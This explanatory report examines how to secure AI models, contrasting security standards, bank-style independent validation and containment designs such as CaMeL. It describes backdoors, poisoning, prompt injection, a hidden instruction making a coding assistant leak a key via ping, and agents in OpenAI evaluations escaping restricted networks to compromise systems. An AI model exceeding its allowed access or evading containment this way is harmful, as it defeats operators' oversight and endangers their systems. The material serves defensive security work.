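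The "SI" in the new titles comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order exempts documents that agencies had already issued, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so the 2025 draft is still called the Cyber AI Profile while the project is now the Cyber SI Profile. The overlays project changed its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS.

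The order defines SI as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, including simple spam filters, so only the name has changed. It does not use "superintelligence" in researchers' usual sense of systems far more capable than people. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser also had 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

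### The ETSI and ISO/IEC standards

Two other standards bodies have finished documents. ETSI, which writes European standards for telecommunications and computing, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard grew partly out of British government guidance, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system.

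The text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The insurer counts as both a developer and an operator, because it fine-tunes the sorter and also runs it. It would have to:

- keep an inventory of its AI assets and how they connect;
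- justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model;
- re-run evaluations on a released model that it intends to use;
- test the system before deployment.

Developers who share model components must also publish their hashes. These are recognisable software practices, but re-running evaluations goes beyond paperwork and tests the model's behaviour. The backdoored sorter would still pass an ordinary accuracy test. ETSI recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and analysing logs for signs that a model's behaviour has changed. Even so, the standard gives an auditor much more to check than ISO/IEC 27001 does, and ETSI has a companion specification on assessing conformance.

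ISO/IEC (2026) published its own standard, 27090, on 14 October. It covers security threats specific to AI and how to detect and mitigate them, for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. In its commentary *ISO/IEC 27090*, IsecT (2026) counts at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. One annex covers AI versions of conventional attacks, which is close to what Grotto and his colleagues would have wanted. The standard's stated aim is to provide information, so it is more useful to a security team learning about these attacks than to an auditor who needs requirements to check.

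### Checks that nobody knows how to perform

Extending existing controls works well when a control concerns a file, an account or a supplier. The main objection is that a tailored control can require a check for which no reliable method exists. For example, NIST's outline includes this in its entry on real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)): "Automated methods identify attempts to subvert the model (i.e., poisoning, evasion)". But an email written to evade the claims sorter can look like any other claim, and so can a poisoned training example. The outline doesn't name a method for distinguishing either from an ordinary claim.

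ETSI's standard has a similar problem. It states that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but it also warns that a higher level of risk will remain despite the controls, and that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Kressel and colleagues, who favour extending existing controls, write that most organisations acquire large language models with "little or no method" of determining the risks.

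A requirement like this can do harm. The insurer could pass the audit by buying a product labelled "AI threat detection" and showing the auditor an invoice and a dashboard. Its managers would then believe that someone was watching for poisoning, which they had no reason to believe under the old framework.

Supporters of extension can reply that security controls have always specified outcomes before the methods for achieving them matured. SP 800-53 requires protection against malicious code, although the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without error. Companies installed imperfect scanners, and the scanners improved. Bezombes and colleagues partly support this reply. They note that committees can draft a first standard and revise it as research progresses, and cite a 2021 ISO/IEC report on the robustness of neural networks. But they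 think some areas are too immature for a fully defined standard.

The comparison with viruses is fair, but virus scanners improved partly because their failures came to light. A missed virus often encrypts a disk or steals data that later turns up for sale, and analysts can then add it to the list. When a backdoor makes the sorter mislabel a fraudulent claim, this looks like an ordinary error, so a useless detector could stay in service for years. Companies would have to create the feedback themselves, for instance by planting backdoors in test copies of a model and counting how many the detector finds.

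Until such results exist, the description of each control could at least include how much of the risk it leaves uncovered. Kressel and colleagues discuss this residual risk, which remains after the controls are in place. NIST's proposed format for an overlay entry has no field for it, so the integrity check on a weight file, which any company can run today, would appear in the same form as the automatic detection of poisoning.

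## The view that models need independent validation and audit

A security team can confirm that nobody has altered the claims sorter's file and that its supplier is reputable. It is less able to judge a test in which the sorter mislabelled 25 of 500 disguised emails. That is a failure rate of 5%, but with a sample this small the true rate could easily be anything from 3% to 7%. Someone also has to ask who wrote the emails, whether a real fraudster would write them differently, and what a mislabelled claim costs. The data scientists who built the sorter could answer some of these questions, but they may not be impartial, because they probably want it in service by the end of the quarter.

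Supporters of independent validation want a separate team that has the expertise to test models and the authority to reject them. Banks have the longest written record of this practice because they relied on models for lending and trading well before the current wave of AI.

### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should manage their models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, defines model risk as the harm from decisions based on "incorrect or misused" outputs. A model can contain an error, or a bank can misuse a sound model, for example by scoring freelancers with a credit model built on salaried borrowers.

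The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The full text of the guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third bank regulator, adopted in 2017, is in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They need technical skill, a good knowledge of the business, explicit authority to challenge the developers and a boss senior enough to get problems fixed. At the insurer, they might report to the chief risk officer while the sorter's developers report to the head of claims.

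The regulators wanted to judge independence by "actions and outcomes", not by a separate reporting line alone. They suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. An insurer can count these cases. If its validators have reviewed 40 models and never changed or refused one, the validation is probably a formality.

The guidance also explains that user complaints are a poor substitute for independent validation because users seldom challenge a result that benefits them. If the sorter helps a claims team clear its queue faster, the team's manager has little reason to ask whether it labels too many claims as routine.

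### What validators examine

Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, is a review of the design. Validators read the documentation, question the main assumptions, check that the training data resembles the cases the model will handle, and compare the design with alternatives. They could ask why the insurer needs a model with billions of weights to sort emails, given that a simple word-count classifier has outperformed language models on a similar task. They would also find that much of the design and most of the data belong to the company that pre-trained the model.

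Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. A common form is back-testing, in which validators test the model on data from a period not used to build it. Banks do this with value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a trading desk could lose in a day. If the bank expects losses to exceed the estimate on one day in 100, it should see two or three such days in 250 trading days. Ten would strongly suggest that the model is wrong, since a correct model would produce that many in fewer than one year in 3,000. For the sorter, the validators could take the claims it labelled routine in March and check in September how many had turned out to be fraudulent.

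The third part, ongoing monitoring, checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. Validators compare it with other models and study overrides, the cases where staff reject its answer. If clerks keep relabelling emails that the sorter marked "routine", the sorter probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year.

Under SR 11-7, validators who found serious problems were expected to stop the model's use or allow it only "under very tight constraints". If nobody could fix the problems, the bank was supposed to reject the model. NIST's draft overlay lets the insurer set itself an easy test. SR 11-7 addresses that weakness because someone with no stake in the result would have to review the test too.

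### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in several ways.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, according to their size and use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |
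| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| If results stay outside the bank's limits | Adjustment or redevelopment "is warranted" | Adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Models it covers | Any statistical or similar method with a quantitative output | Complex quantitative methods, except generative and agentic AI |

The new validation section also drops the sentence about rejecting a model. The agencies add that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. In 2012, a validator who wanted to block a model could cite what the bank's examiners expected. That argument is weaker now, so a refusal depends more on whether the bank's own managers support it.

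The agencies now accept that, for some models, measuring how the model reaches its answers or comparing it with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory. Validators would need this flexibility for an AI model like the sorter, because nobody has a theory of what each of its weights does.

### Why generative AI was left out

The agencies explained in one line that they excluded generative and agentic AI models because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay in scope, and banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls for the excluded ones.

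If a bank sorted its mail with the word-count classifier, the guidance would apply. If it used a fine-tuned language model for the same job, the guidance might well not apply, because the model generates text, even if it only ever outputs a label. The language model is harder to understand and has a longer supply chain, yet the bank would get less direction on validating it.

Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but a weaker reason to exclude these models from a document of general principles, since the case for independent testing doesn't depend on the technology. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, told the White House's science office that the 2011 guidance still gave banks "an effective foundation" even as they adopted AI, though it wanted the guidance clarified (CBA, 2025). But an annual review suits a credit model better than a vendor's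 language model that may change several times a year, and outcomes analysis is difficult when a summary has no single right answer.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. In May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for an assessment of whether its AI guidance was "fit for the future", as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. By June examiners were already asking banks how they used AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and were relying on existing frameworks such as model risk management, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

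On 4 November 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework covers 16 topics, including testing, internal audit and independent challenge, and ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more independent validation than a sophisticated model that drafts internal memos.

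The framework addresses security much more directly than the bank guidance did. It names prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC also recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that change often, give varying answers or depend on another company's model, and encourages tests with hostile inputs. But the framework creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

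The framework is also aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. An ordinary fraud classifier still falls under SR 26-2, whose validation section doesn't mention attackers, even though fraudsters have a strong incentive to evade the classifier.

### What an auditor needs to see

A bank's own validators can usually get whatever the developers have, but an outside auditor or a company that has bought a model depends on what the developer will show them.

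| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send test emails and count the failures | Why the model fails, or what it does with inputs nobody tried |
| Weights | Calculate the most damaging inputs, study the model's internal workings, retrain a copy | What data went into it and how the developer tested it |
| Training records | Check the data sources, the code and earlier test results | Whether the records are complete and true |
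| A visit | Question staff and compare the records with what they do | What happens after the visit |

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor limited to queries can find failures but has trouble explaining them, and can easily miss rare ones. An auditor with the weights can search for rare failures directly, and can fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether unwanted behaviour has been hidden rather than removed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have documentation, code, data and the results of internal tests.

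An obvious objection from developers is that an auditor with the weights could leak them. The paper proposed that auditors could run their analysis on the developer's machines without taking a copy, work in a secure room on the developer's premises, or accept legal penalties for a leak. These arrangements are feasible for a large developer and a few specialist auditors, but much less realistic for a medium-sized insurer with one of a vendor's many thousands of contracts.

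SR 26-2 notes that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still describes it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and development data. It does not resolve this conflict. A buyer's realistic option is a better contract, and lawyers commenting on the OCC framework suggest asking for audit rights, notice of material changes to the model and the right to test it. The vendor may also rely on another company's model, and the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the bank may have no contract with that company.

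If full access is rare, an audit report should at least state how much the auditor saw. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI developers. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A grade like this would help the insurer, which can't audit its vendor. The insurer would still need to know whether the auditor had examined the particular model it was buying.

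There are still no agreed methods for such audits. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research about what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for top-level adversarial testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both services, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. RAND, a research institute that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings are only opinion, but they suggest that an auditor asked to confirm an AI company's security today would have to work out much of the method themselves.

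### Audit duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires internal audits at planned intervals by objective and impartial auditors. A company can also hire an outside body to certify its management system. But both internal and outside auditors examine that system, so they can be satisfied without testing any AI model.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provision on pre-trained components describes the insurer's backdoored download almost exactly. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance,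 but probably not sorting claims emails.

For most uses on that list, including insurance pricing, the Act also lets developers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The Act therefore lists attacks that SR 11-7 left out, but for these uses it does not require the independent validation that was central to SR 11-7. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing.

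### Built for error

The main objection to the bank precedent is that its methods are designed to find mistakes, while an attacker searches for the one input that fools the model. SR 11-7's sensitivity analysis, in which validators change inputs slightly and check whether the output changes sharply, comes closest to a security test. But a bank's validators vary inputs like interest rates, which no one sets to fool the model.

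Outcomes analysis can also miss a backdoor. Suppose the insurer's sorter handles 10,000 emails a month and mislabels 5% of them, or 500. Chance alone will typically move that monthly total up or down by about 22. A fraudster who uses the backdoor ten times a month adds at most ten errors, which nobody would notice in the total. Those errors may not even be counted, because when the insurer pays a fraudulent claim without question, its records show "routine" as the correct label.

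One reply is that validation of models under attack already exists, but outside banking. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a comment on a draft of NIST's AI framework, complains that NIST ignored "the long history of model risk management" at companies whose models face attackers, meaning spam and malware filters. It was written in a personal capacity by a member of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that works on AI security. Attackers were already getting past a spam filter from the security company Sophos in 2003, probably by adding extra words to their messages, and defenders have been retraining filters ever since. By 2018 Facebook's spam model used the user's behavior, which is harder to fake, instead of the message's content.

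People who run such filters assume that attackers will get through. They measure how long that takes (time-to-bypass) and how quickly they can deploy a fix (response time). If attackers usually need three months to get past a filter and the company replaces it every month, most attacks will fail. Both measures are useful for the claims sorter too, and an independent team could report them to management.

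They also conflict with bank practice. If a full review takes six weeks and the insurer retrains its sorter every month, it will replace each model before the review is finished. Slow approval also lengthens the response time. The insurer could agree a fixed set of tests for routine retraining and keep the full review for a new base model or a new use. SR 11-7 allowed this, since it required fresh validation only for material changes.

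Two things that validators often want could help an attacker, according to the AI Village comment. Explanations of a model's decisions show an attacker what to change, though this risk is manageable if only the validators see them. Training a model to resist altered inputs lowers its accuracy and can shorten the time an attacker needs to bypass it, so the insurer should measure whether this training helps its own model before requiring it. The comment gives no data for either claim, so both rest on one practitioner's experience.

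The bigger difficulty is that a successful backdoor, unlike missed spam, stays hidden, so the insurer would have to look for its own failures. Suppose 8,000 of its monthly emails are labelled "routine", ten of them because of the backdoor, and investigators fully check a random 200. Their chance of picking at least one of the ten is about 22% in any month and about 95% over a year. They would still have to recognise the claim as fraudulent and then notice the same odd phrase in others. But the check is cheap and needs no access to the weights. A validation team with no stake in the sorter's success is more likely to insist on it than the claims department is.

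### Validators under pressure

Formally independent validators may still approve a flawed model. In 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit that had exceeded its risk limits wanted a new value-at-risk model, which cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The bank's model review group approved it. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made risk look smaller. The unit went on to lose more than $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades. The bank's investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the unit and may have overlooked flaws as a result.

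The bank lost money because its traders took huge positions, and the faulty model did not cause those trades. But the case shows how hard effective challenge is, even at a bank with a large, specialised review group. The reviewers were competent enough to find the error and worked in a separate part of the organisation, but they seem to have lacked the influence to tell an important unit to wait.

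An insurer would also have trouble finding qualified reviewers, because few people can both attack a language model and understand insurance claims. Outside specialists can help. The AI Village comment argues for them also because they are independent, whereas internal audits carry the bias of the company and the team that built the model. But a specialist who wants next year's contract has an incentive to be agreeable, much as an employee does.

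SR 11-7 recognised that validators could not always run the tests they needed before a model went into use. In those cases banks were to document this, tell users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls, such as limits on what the model could be used for.

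## The view that models cannot be verified and must be contained

SR 11-7 treated limits on a model's use as a fallback for banks that could not test it properly. Supporters of the third view make such limits the main defence because they doubt that any available check can show that a model is safe. The backdoored claims sorter passed its hash check and its accuracy test, and validators who find no failure may have missed the trigger phrase.

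*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should treat a model the way an operating system treats a program it doesn't trust. The paper neither assumes nor rules out a backdoor in the model's weights. Software outside the model checks every action the model requests against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. This should still work after a vendor replaces the model without notice, which is an advantage for a company that can't examine the weights.

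### No boundary between data and instructions

Like NVIDIA, many security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C called the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable fix and prompt injection may never have one.

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the operator's instructions and the customer's email as one string of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model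 may comply.

Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to the operator. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates a firm boundary. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He recommends a simple rule: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. In symbols:

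P(while reading) = P(account) ∩ P(author₁) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ)

Each P is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only actions that appear in every set. A stranger who emails the insurer can't search the customer database, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

The argument is convincing for prompt injection, but it doesn't cover evasion or backdoors, which also affect classifiers that take no instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attackers have repeatedly evaded defences built into image classifiers and, more recently, language models. They conjecture that persistent attackers will always defeat a model's own separation of instructions from data.

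### Where each limit applies

| Measure | Layer that enforces it | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access controls in the mail and claims systems | The sorter can read one mailbox and set labels, but can't send or delete mail |
| Separate identity | Identity management | The sorter has its own account, with credentials that soon expire |
| Restricted outbound connections | Network segmentation and the gateway | The model server can reach the mail server and nothing else |
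| Approval of consequential actions | The claims software that carries out the action | A clerk confirms a payment before the software releases it |
| Separation of instructions from data | The software that runs the model | An email can't determine which action comes next |

Companies sometimes try to set these limits in the model's instructions, for example by telling it to show users only the records they are cleared to see. Anyone who manipulates the model can get past such instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training body. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend filtering the records by the user's permissions before they reach the model.

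The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example of excessive privilege. An AI agent that installs security patches can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The deletion would fail if the agent's account had no write access to the logs. The agencies also want every agent to have its own identity and keys. If three agents share an account, each has all the permissions that any of them needs, and the company can't cut off one without cutting off the other two.

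Restricting outbound connections makes data theft harder even after an attacker has fooled the model. In August 2026 the NCSC advised companies to block connections by default where possible and allow only those a task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Even a small exception can let data out. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the assistant read a secret key and include it in the address it pinged, so that looking up the address sent the key to the attacker.

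Agents can also escape containment through a service they are allowed to use. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with restricted network access reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Christodorescu and colleagues blame incomplete containment and reject the conclusion that containment is futile. Their diagnosis is fair, but it means a company has to find every such route in advance, and most insurers are less able to do this than OpenAI.

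Human approval has a similar weakness, because people may approve requests they don't understand. A clerk who confirms 200 payments a day will probably stop reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include deleting critical records and opening outbound connections.

Most of these measures are ordinary controls, and the agencies want companies to manage AI security within existing frameworks, so in practice the third view overlaps heavily with the first. The two views differ over controls meant to detect poisoning or evasion, which supporters of containment may use but would not rely on.

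### CaMeL and its successors

An assistant must be specially designed to keep untrusted text from determining its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known such design, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose an adjuster asks an assistant to find a garage's invoice in the mailbox and send the amount to the payments team.

1. A privileged model reads the adjuster's request, but no emails, and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, send it to payments.
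2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the amount, it passes the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against security policies before each action.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no way to send anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, explains that the injection can only change the value of a variable. Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that outside text cannot add an action to the program. The policies protect the values, for instance by forbidding payments to an account number that came from an email.

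Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the cost. They ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks and compared it with RANDORI, their own design. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Design | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
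| RANDORI | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

With so few different tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are 19 to 27 percentage points. A second model showed the same drop, from 34 completed tasks to 18.

Strict policies block many ordinary tasks because those tasks require acting on outside text. If a customer asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, for example, the account number has to come from the file. RANDORI lets the planning model mark such values as acceptable before it has seen any outside text. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the task was to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker exploited this exception by replacing the file's contents.

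*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together, because text that one agent handled as data can reach the next as an instruction. In the demonstration, a line planted in a database made one of three agents email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three ran CaMeL. The researchers' successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that attacks adapted to it might succeed.

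Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without security policies, so a company that needs them would probably see a larger drop. The company might also have to build the system itself, because SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL.

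Even a fixed plan leaves an attacker some influence, because outside text can affect which branch the program follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The agents' plans included closing cookie notices, so an attacker could put a fake notice inside an advertisement and get the agent to click it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later defence that blocks some of these attacks but leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content.

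### What the sorter could still do

The insurer's sorter doesn't need CaMeL, because it never chooses actions. It only returns a label, and an ordinary program moves the email to the matching queue. With its permissions restricted as in the table of measures, a manipulated sorter can't release a payment, send claims data to an outsider or delete a complaint. The program can also reject any output that isn't on the list of labels, which stops the sorter from passing a hostile instruction to another system.

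The model can still return the wrong label. It could send urgent claims to the back of the queue, or flag every email for a fraud check until the investigators can't keep up. It could also mark a fraudulent claim as routine, as the backdoor does.

David C's rule suggests limiting this last harm by treating each label as if the claimant had chosen it. The insurer would let claimants pick "car" or "home" on a web form, but it would never let them choose to skip the fraud check. The sorter may therefore add a check but never remove one. The trigger phrase then gains the fraudster little, because the claim still goes through the checks that every claim gets. This takes more staff time, since the insurer can no longer use the sorter to decide which claims need less scrutiny.

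Capping automatic payments is a cheaper compromise. If the insurer automatically pays only routine claims of up to €500, a fraudster who gets ten claims a month past the sorter can take at most €60,000 a year. The insurer can decide whether the savings are worth that risk without knowing whether the sorter has a backdoor.

### When the answer is the harm

Some models are useful only because their answers let people or systems skip a check. A fraud model scores claims so that investigators can ignore most of them, and a malware detector lets a file run by classifying it as clean. An attacker who can make either model give the wrong answer can do damage without the model having any extra permissions. Restricting a model's access can even weaken security, because a malware detector can't scan a folder it can't read.

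This is the main objection to containment, and containment's supporters partly concede it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, classes a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability issue rather than a security violation. That keeps its guarantees precise, but the insurer loses the same money under either label. The underlying problem, described in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), is that the model often becomes a central part of the trusted computing base, the set of components on which a system's security depends. For example, a company can't treat its malware detector as untrusted if the detector decides which files run.

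One reply is that no single model's answer should be decisive. Two detectors that each miss 5% of malware would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. The real figure would be higher, because a trick that fools one model often works on another. The company can also open the file in an isolated environment first, which contains the file instead of the model.

David C says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The insurer could score claims with a simpler classifier, which is immune to prompt injection because it doesn't follow instructions. But attackers can evade simple classifiers too, so the insurer would still need people to test the classifier with hostile claims.

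### The cost in usefulness

Companies often want an assistant that reads private data, handles messages from strangers and communicates with the outside world. The guidance in Help Net Security warns against giving one agent all three abilities, because a planted instruction could then make it send private data out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go much further and advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. That would rule out most of the work worth automating at an insurer, because its claims files contain medical reports and bank details.

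Supporters can reply that the loss of usefulness from containment depends on the task and the model. The sorter loses nothing when it can no longer send mail, because it never needed to, and the strongest models lost the least under multi-CaMeL. The insurer can also split an assistant into two models. One reads customers' emails and fills in a form, and the other acts on the form without seeing the emails. This works only if the fields are numbers, dates and choices from a list, since a free-text field would let a hostile instruction reach the second model.

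## What attackers have done: malicious files or manipulated models

Suppose the insurer can fund only one project. It could tighten how it downloads and runs models, which is ordinary security work, or pay a team to attack its claims sorter. The documented breaches suggest that real attackers mostly target the software around models. If so, the first project covers most of the present risk, and companies can largely rely on extending the controls they have. Spam and fraud are an important exception, because the attacker profits directly from a model's wrong answer.

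### How loading a model can run code

Many models come as files in pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when someone loads the file:

1. Put some values, such as numbers or text, in a temporary store.
2. Find a function by its name and import it.
3. Call the function with the stored values.
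4. Add the result to the object under construction.

A legitimate file uses the second and third steps for tasks like rebuilding a table of weights. But whoever makes the file chooses the function, and pickle accepts almost any function Python can reach, including one that passes commands to the operating system. If an engineer at the insurer loads a malicious file, the command runs with the engineer's permissions before the model processes any emails, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

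Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file holds only weights, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). A header lists the name, dimensions and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. It can also check the size of each table. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes.

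Safetensors makes a file safe to load, but the weights can still be manipulated. The insurer's backdoored sorter would load normally and then mislabel the fraudster's claim. The format also doesn't protect an engineer who runs a malicious script from the same download.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 9,544 pickle-based models in 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (project folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026. These models were all in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the total. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories. The two figures suggest that newer projects mostly use safer formats while many older pickle models remain popular. They don't measure a decline, because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension, which is less reliable.

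### Scanners and restricted loaders

A company that needs a pickle model can scan it before loading it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones, a list of safe ones, or both. The company can instead use a restricted loader, which runs the instructions but refuses any function that is not on its safe list. PyTorch, the leading software for building models, has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6.

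Judging a function by its name causes false alarms, because harmless models and attacks use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on 706 models they had inspected and found benign. It wrongly flagged 177 (25%). The sample was unusual because it consisted of 685 models without a valid Hugging Face scan result and 21 that the site had labelled "unsafe". Even without those 21, the false alarm rate was 22.8%.

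If one in 1,000 of the models a company downloads is malicious, a scanner that flags a quarter of the harmless ones produces about 250 false alarms for each real one. At that rate, people will probably stop reading the alarms. Attackers can also evade existing scanners.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, is a restricted loader with a different safe list for each software library that produces models. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions an honest model needs, then blocks the rest during loading. The researchers compared it with PyTorch's loader and a scanner called ModelScan:

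| Tool | Harmless models accepted, of 252 | Malicious models stopped, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 236 | 75 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 | 84 |

PickleBall typically added less than 2% to loading time, but it blocked a fifth of the harmless models, including 36 of 51 from one popular image-recognition library. An attacker might also be able to combine permitted functions to do harm, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

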